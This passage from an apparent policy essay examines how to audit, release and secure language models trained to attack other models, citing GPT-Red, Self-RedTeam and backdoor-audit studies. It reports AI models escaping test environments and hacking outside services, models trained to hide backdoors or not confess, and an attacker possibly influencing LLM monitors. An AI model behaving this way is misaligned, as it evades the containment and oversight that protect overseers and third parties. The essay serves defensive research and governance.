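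The main difficulty in testing an attack-trained model is that a model trained to defend is also trained on attacks. Words associated with jailbreaks might become more likely in any model that has learned to recognise jailbreaks. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, met a similar problem when looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they were not detections.

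The equivalent control is a model trained to resist the same attacks but never rewarded for writing any. A difference between that model and the finished one would be better evidence of attack training, though it still wouldn't be evidence of skill. Finding no difference would not be reassuring either. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a developer could train a backdoored model to evade each type of detection tested, and that no detection method resisted every kind of evasion.

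How a model learned a behaviour also affects how easily a tester can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made audits harder still. Before relying on internal traces, a tester should therefore check whether they reveal attack skill in a model known to have learned it through self-play.

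### Access for outside testers

Anyone can test a published model, but to measure leftover skill, outsiders also need a baseline to compare it with. They may not have a good one if the developer doesn't share the earlier model.

Government testers have had some of the necessary access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute received helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, internal policies and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could test others separately. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response.

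The institute was testing how well the models and their safeguards resisted attack. To measure the models' own attack skill, it would also need the earlier checkpoint and permission to fine-tune, and OpenAI's list includes neither.

Outside testers need enough time as well. In the same account, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in an OpenAI agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further work, its team combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

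The people judging the results should not know which model is which. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing contest, the searching team still classified only two of the five models correctly after 80 more person-hours with fine-tuning, partly because some harmless models also improved. Including an unlabelled copy of the earlier model would show how often a team suspects a model that never had attack training.

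### Choosing targets and judges

A target that wasn't used in training may still be too similar to the defenders that were. For example, La Malfa and colleagues used ordinary Qwen models as targets, and their attackers had started from those same models. An attacker may do well against such targets because it has learned weaknesses common to that family. The tester should therefore include targets from other families and report the results for each family separately. If residual skill is 15 points against models from the same family and zero against others, the training has probably taught a narrow skill.

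The targets should also differ in difficulty. If every attack fails, or nearly every attack succeeds, the test can't show which model is the better attacker.

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. If it recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the rate it reports is

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. True success rates of 12% and 18% become reported rates of about 15.2% and 20.3%, so the difference shrinks from 6 points to about 5. The problem is more serious if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If both models really succeed 12% of the time, but the finished model's more elaborate attacks raise its f to 8%, its reported rate will be about 2.6 points higher than the other model's.

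A judge from outside the training makes this less likely, because the finished model had no chance to learn that judge's mistakes. People should also check both accepted and rejected attempts from each model, so that the tester can estimate s and f separately and correct the rates. Copied requests should not count as successes, nor should cases where the target would have complied without any attack.

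### The danger of building an attacker

The fine-tuning tests create the kind of model the developer is worried about. They also produce working attacks, which may be dangerous even if the model that wrote them is kept private. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues faced a similar problem with gpt-oss. They described their training in general terms but did not release the fine-tuned weights.

An attack-skill audit needs restraint. The tester can start with the smallest training sets and stop once the difference between the models is clear. Only a few people need access to the fine-tuned copies, which the developer can delete after others have checked the results. If an attack works on a widely used model, the tester should report it privately to that model's developer.

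For a model trained at GPT-Red's scale, even this may be too risky without very strong security. A developer could reasonably skip the largest fine-tuning tests, but should then state the most training it tried. If the skill did not return within 100 examples, for instance, the developer would know only that restoring it takes more than 100 examples of that kind.

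## What to release, to whom, and with what protection

An audit is most useful to a developer who can still withhold something. What they can withhold depends on which weights the attacker's reward changed. Developers choose those weights before training starts, often to save memory or improve the defender.

### What each arrangement lets a developer withhold

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, as a separate model and kept it for internal use while releasing GPT-5.6. The reward for attacking never changed GPT-5.6's weights, so nobody has to show that later refusal training or unlearning removed an attack skill.

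The policy also has drawbacks. Someone must guard GPT-Red for as long as it exists, and OpenAI plans to train stronger versions, so a theft would become more serious over time. Outsiders can't test their own systems with GPT-Red or check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI could delete the model once it had produced its attacks, but it would lose a fixed opponent for testing later models, along with the product of an enormous training run. Deletion makes more sense for a small attack model that a developer can retrain in an afternoon.

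A developer that trains each role as an adapter on a frozen base can publish the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's private. This takes far fewer computing resources than training two full models. However, the defender may be weaker. La Malfa and colleagues found that, at 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's shared-weight defender resisted attacks better than a defender with its own adapter.

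When the attacker and defender share weights, there is no separate attacker model to withhold. The developer can publish the shared model with whatever attack skill remains, or keep it on its own servers, where it can filter requests and withdraw the model. Hosting excludes people who need to run the model themselves, such as researchers who study its internals. The developer could also take the version of the model from before attack training, train it on the defender's answers, and publish that instead, though this is untested.

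Some developers may not need to reward the attacker, since Paulus and colleagues' defender kept most of its improvement without that reward. A developer planning to use shared weights should first compare training with and without the reward, because it may add too little protection to justify the problems it creates at release.

### The safeguards proposed for Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues propose three safeguards for their models. The first is a standing instruction to refuse requests that resemble the attack template. The second is a classifier, such as LlamaGuard, that screens requests and answers during generation and can stop an answer partway. They also promise to gate downloads, requiring users to acknowledge the risks and agree to legitimate uses only.

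| Safeguard | On a service the developer runs | Once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Stops simple attempts, but may miss other wordings | The holder can delete it |
| Classifier | Can interrupt an attack and alert the provider | The holder can leave it off, since it is a separate program |
| Use agreement | Gives the provider grounds to close an account | The promise remains, but nothing in the weights enforces it |

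The classifier is the most promising of these on a hosted service, because Self-RedTeam's reward favoured attacks that the judge could still recognise as harmful. Once someone has downloaded the model, only the agreement can still have any effect. It may deter a university or company with a reputation to protect, but it will hardly stop someone who already intends to break the law, and it may not bind people who get the model from someone else.

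### What Liu and colleagues released

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the *Model Card for Self-RedTeam-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, users must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. The card doesn't mention any review of applicants. It presents the model as a safer version of Qwen, but it also documents an attacker mode, which it says is for research only. The download includes the role instructions for both modes, so someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't have to guess the wording that triggers its attack skill.

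Of the three safeguards, only the gate is visible in this release. The card's examples use Qwen's ordinary system message, without the proposed instruction to refuse, and run the model without a classifier. Anyone who builds a public service on these weights would have to add both the instruction and the classifier.

A gate also becomes less effective as more people pass through it. The card shows 29 downloads in a month, which at that rate would be about 300 in ten months. If each download came from a different person, and each person had a 1% chance of passing the model on, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

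People can get an equivalent model in other ways. *Self-RedTeam* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has public training code and data, and it reports using four graphics processors for training and four less powerful ones for the judge. A Hugging Face user, xudongwu, has since posted a reproduction made with that code. The page, *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, also includes adapters for individual roles and shows no comparable gate.

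The release still seems reasonable, since a misuser could cheaply train a better attacker from the same public models. The gate can't keep misusers from getting the model, but it is still useful because it provides a list of people to contact if a problem turns up. The same terms would be far too weak for a model with as much attack training as GPT-Red.

### Whether to publish attackers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their model's attacks against less secure systems, but they argue that finding weaknesses is a necessary step towards fixing them. Publishing the models also let others check their work, as Wen and colleagues did. Anyone could use the released checkpoints to run the missing before-and-after test of attack skill, since the original Qwen models are public too.

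Other researchers have published models or software built for attacking. *Attacker-v0.1* (Lei, 2025) offers a 15-billion-parameter attacker under a research-only licence and lists eight universities and companies whose researchers have used it. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) released its attack-training project under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Small laboratories and companies that can't afford to build their own attackers benefit most from such releases.

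The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can recall them, so a developer has to consider future elicitation methods as well as current ones. Waiting also has a downside, because defenders can't use the attacker to find weaknesses in the meantime.

This dispute is easier to resolve for methods and measurements than for weights. OpenAI published a detailed account of how it trained GPT-Red but did not release the model. Other researchers can therefore study the approach, though only organisations with a great deal of computing power can reproduce it at full scale. Outsiders still have to take figures such as GPT-Red's 84% success rate on trust. Private access for independent testers would help. OpenAI has already given the UK AI Security Institute models without their usual refusals, and it could let the institute repeat some of GPT-Red's tests without giving it the weights.

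### Guarding an attacker that stays private

Model weights are files that someone can steal. In a 2024 article about OpenAI's security plans, The Decoder reported that the company believes models must be online to be useful, which exposes them to attack. An attack model used only internally has no customers, so its developer can keep it on a few machines without internet access.

OpenAI says its general defences combine access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, insider-threat programmes, and egress controls, which restrict what can leave a network. Egress controls work particularly well for large models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte. If the network let out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 100 days to copy it.

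An attacker's adapter is much easier to steal. The largest adapters in *The Attacker in the Mirror* have about 250 million parameters, or half a gigabyte at two bytes each, and could be copied out under the same limit in little more than an hour. If the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter. A developer that trains a strong attacker as an adapter should restrict who can read the file, because it is too small for the limit to protect it.

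A model can evidently harm outsiders without being stolen or released. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer. Training a model to attack gives the developer more reason to contain it.

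On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing, with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack these layers, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by unexpected paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Nobody had found these weaknesses when the company designed the environments, which is a good reason to test containment with capable attackers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI said the same day that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models.

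OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. An attacker model that stays private is never deployed externally, so it depends entirely on the protections for the first two stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

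At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a model could write 3,500 more tokens in that time, enough for several attacks. The stop order can cut short a long campaign, but it can't recall an attack the model has already sent, so the offline environment matters more. Developers should also avoid relying on language models alone to monitor an attacker. GPT-Red's training rewards it for making other models follow unauthorised instructions, so it might also influence a monitor that reads its output. No published test appears to have measured this risk.

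The developer also has to protect the attacks themselves. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the attacks had to pass through the systems that train its products, and more people may have access to the attacks than to GPT-Red.

Written records can help a developer keep track of these release and protection decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that as a long-term aim. A safety case for an attacker model should cover who can query it, which systems it can reach, where its attacks go and when the developer will delete old checkpoints.

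### Access for vetted defenders

A developer can also give an attacker model, or some of its abilities, to people it has vetted. OpenAI does this with hacking abilities through Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to find and exploit software flaws and to refuse fewer requests.

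OpenAI measured how often each version responded to requests for advanced hacking work:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself refused nearly everything. If a developer gave vetted researchers an attack-trained model without its filters, it might also refuse most of their requests, and they might need a separately trained version.

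These percentages measure willingness, and the differences in ability are less clear. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. On a harder one, Sol did better under the standard limit of 300 turns, but its lead narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. The public model therefore has much of the restricted model's ability, and the Red tier mainly controls access to a model that will use it. A shared-weight model that has learned to refuse attack requests could also retain much of the ability to carry them out.

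Defenders had asked for more access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many were running into high refusal rates on leading models. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests how much they might gain. The model found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and limiting such abilities to a few selected organisations, partly because less advanced models already help attackers and many defenders are responsible for old and poorly patched systems.

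To control access, OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and requires legal attestations. Since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. A key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the model. Axios also reports that companies such as IBM and Accenture can build the models into products and services for their own customers. This helps many more defenders, but OpenAI has to rely on those companies to know who they are.

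OpenAI won't share GPT-Red even on these terms, but it could run the attacks itself, which would be safer. It did this with Andon Labs' vending-machine agent, testing the agent and disclosing the weaknesses without releasing GPT-Red. Other companies could submit their agents for the same testing, provided they proved that the systems were theirs. They would learn about their own agents' weaknesses without being able to use GPT-Red against anyone else's. The service would still need human testers, who The Next Web reports keep finding problems that GPT-Red misses.

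### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers many of these measures in general terms. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, written by independent experts in 2025, has a safety and security chapter that applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to running tests that bring out as much of a model's ability as realistic misusers could, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting each model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, which also covers measuring what misusers could do with a model, preventing theft and documenting safeguards.

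Neither text mentions adversarial-role training. A developer could thoroughly test a model for help with biological weapons and hacking, as both documents encourage, without checking whether it had become better at writing jailbreaks for other models. Small research models like Self-RedTeam's also fall outside the EU chapter. The gap would be easy to close, because large developers could disclose this training in reports they already write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has chapters on security risk management and model reporting.

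### Recommendations

The right choice depends on how the developer trained the attacker and how strong the model is. Some of these recommendations have better evidence than others.

| Arrangement | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on collected attacks only | Release as usual, after checking whether the model repeats the attacks | Fairly good: the model earned no reward for writing attacks |
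| Separate attacker, small | Publish the defender, and consider publishing the attacker for research | Fairly good: a similar attacker costs little to train |
| Separate attacker, on GPT-Red's scale | Publish or serve only the defender, and keep the attacker offline | Good: GPT-Red succeeded where its starting model stalled |
| Separate adapters | Publish the base and the defender's adapter, and check that nobody has merged in the attacker's | Good on what the published weights contain; mixed on how well the defender performs |
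| Shared weights, small model from a public base | Publish with clear documentation, preferably after an audit | Moderate: nobody has measured the residual skill, but a misuser has cheap alternatives |
| Shared weights, strong model | Avoid this arrangement; if training has already happened, keep the model on the developer's servers until an audit with fine-tuning finds little added skill | Indirect: it combines GPT-Red's results with studies of other hidden abilities |

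The recommendation for strong shared-weight models is the most restrictive and has the least direct evidence. It is still sensible, because a developer at that scale can afford a separate attacker and could never recall the weights after a mistake. This advice could change if an audit of small models found no added skill after fine-tuning across several model families, in tests large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. Developers would then have some reason to try shared weights on larger models.

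However they release a model, developers should state in the model card whether a reward for successful attacks changed the released weights. They should also name the exact starting model and, where it is safe, make it available so that outsiders can measure the difference. Anyone who retrains the released model or merges it with another should repeat this information in their own model card, since their users would otherwise have no reason to test for an attack skill.
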